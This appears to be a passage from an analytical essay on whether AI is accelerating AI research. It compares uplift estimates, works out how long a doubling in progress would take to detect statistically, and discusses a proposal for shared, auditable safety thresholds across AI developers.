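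Those central figures fall slightly short of a doubling by AI alone. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. If the causes multiply instead, AI alone would have raised it to 2^0.8, or about 1.74. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.25 on the first calculation or 2.4 on the second. Both values lie well within METR's range. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Whether it has depends partly on whether the threshold requires AI to be the main cause of a doubling or to be able to produce one by itself.

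AI's contribution can also be larger than the measured acceleration. Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining exponential growth takes more and more research. Suppose progress would have slowed from 15 points a year to 10 without AI, but AI raised it to 20. The slope ratio is only 1.33, although progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. A test based on the old trend would understate AI's contribution, because the right comparison is with the pace without AI, which nobody can observe.

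Researchers therefore look for evidence inside the laboratory, such as how much more work each researcher gets done. This figure, called uplift, isn't the same as faster progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI had raised researchers' productivity 1.6-fold, and calculates that this would speed up overall progress about 1.2-fold. These two numbers fit the formula

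overall speed-up = uplift^0.39

The exponent depends heavily on the assumed need for compute, but the formula gives an idea of how different estimates of uplift compare.

| Evidence | Uplift | Overall speed-up implied |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's estimate around the release of Mythos Preview | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's lower limit, from the amount of code | 2 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates for Mythos Preview | 4 | 1.7 |
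| Staff's own estimates for the best internal model in autumn 2026 | 12 | 2.6 |

By this formula, researchers would need to become about six times as productive to double the pace of progress.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) made the estimate from code. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption is also doubtful, because an AI system can easily write more code than a person would need for the same result.

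According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the twelvefold figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack. METR's trial with experienced developers showed that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The self-reports show that staff find the newer models much more useful, but can't establish whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

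### How long a doubling takes to show

A threshold is useful only if someone notices in time that a developer has crossed it. Suppose the old pace was exactly 15 points a year, it doubles overnight, and a new record comes every three months. Epoch's margin for GPT-5 spanned 12 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 3 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the new slope is

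3 / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where tᵢ is the date of each model in years and t̄ their average date. The table adds and subtracts two standard errors from the true new pace of 30 points.

| Months since the change | Models on the new line | Likely range of the measured pace | As a ratio to the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 13 to 47 | 0.9 to 3.1 |
| 9 | 4 | 19 to 41 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| 12 | 5 | 22 to 38 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
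| 18 | 7 | 25 to 35 | 1.7 to 2.3 |

After six months, a doubling in the pace of progress may still look like no change. It takes about nine months to rule out the old pace and a year or more to rule out a 1.5-fold speed-up. By the ninth month, developers have made as much progress as they would have made in eighteen months at the old pace.

Real delays could be longer. If saturated benchmarks doubled the error in each score, it would take about a year instead of nine months to rule out the old pace. The index also can't reflect faster research until that research has produced a trained model. Giving outsiders access to unreleased models shortens the delay because they don't have to wait for a public launch.

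Acting on less evidence shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, which were already common when Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated records of steady progress. Requiring the doubling to last would prevent many of these false alarms but would delay the warning.

Even a lasting doubling in the pace of progress doesn't show that a feedback loop has started. Globaia describes two possibilities that fit METR's results equally well. If the pace jumped once and now stays at twice its old level, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If each gain speeds up the next, 2027 will bring four to five years' worth, according to a model by the AI Futures Project. Waiting to see which is right would use up much of the time a warning is supposed to provide.

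### A common threshold for all developers

Each developer currently sets its own thresholds and often tests them with private data. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a shared minimum that outsiders could check, while leaving companies free to adopt stricter rules. They argue that if one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable threshold, its competitors will feel pressure to do the same.

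For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues would base thresholds on expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks times the chance of success times the damage per success. Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so they use the rate of progress instead. An auditor would choose a measure of AI progress, establish its baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. They believe this procedure already covers the wording used by all three major companies.

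A common procedure would be an improvement because it would stop each company from choosing the breakpoint that suits it. But the auditor would still have to make the choices that caused Anthropic's ratio to vary from 1.86 to 4.28 and METR's from 1.1 to 2.9. Comparing a company with its own past could penalise one that is catching up, while comparing it with the whole industry could hide an acceleration at a company that had been behind.

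The baseline also has to stay fixed. If auditors compared each year with the previous two, a pace that doubled and stayed doubled would count as normal after two years. A pace that rose 20% a year would never look alarming compared with the year before, but it would more than double in four years.

The procedure measures the pace of progress and not its cause, so a doubling of the pace would count even if it came from human ideas or bigger training runs. Ignoring the cause makes the threshold easier to audit, and rapid progress leaves less time to prepare regardless of its cause. But a company that had enlarged its training run once might face the same restrictions as one whose AI had begun to improve itself.

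Auditors would also need access to unreleased models and the power to impose consequences. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement would have to wait for an oversight body with such powers. The rule would have to specify how much certainty it requires. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would trigger a rule that acts when a doubling is plausible, but not one that requires near certainty. Companies and regulators should choose between these rules before they see the next ratio, based on whether a needless pause would do more damage than a missed warning.
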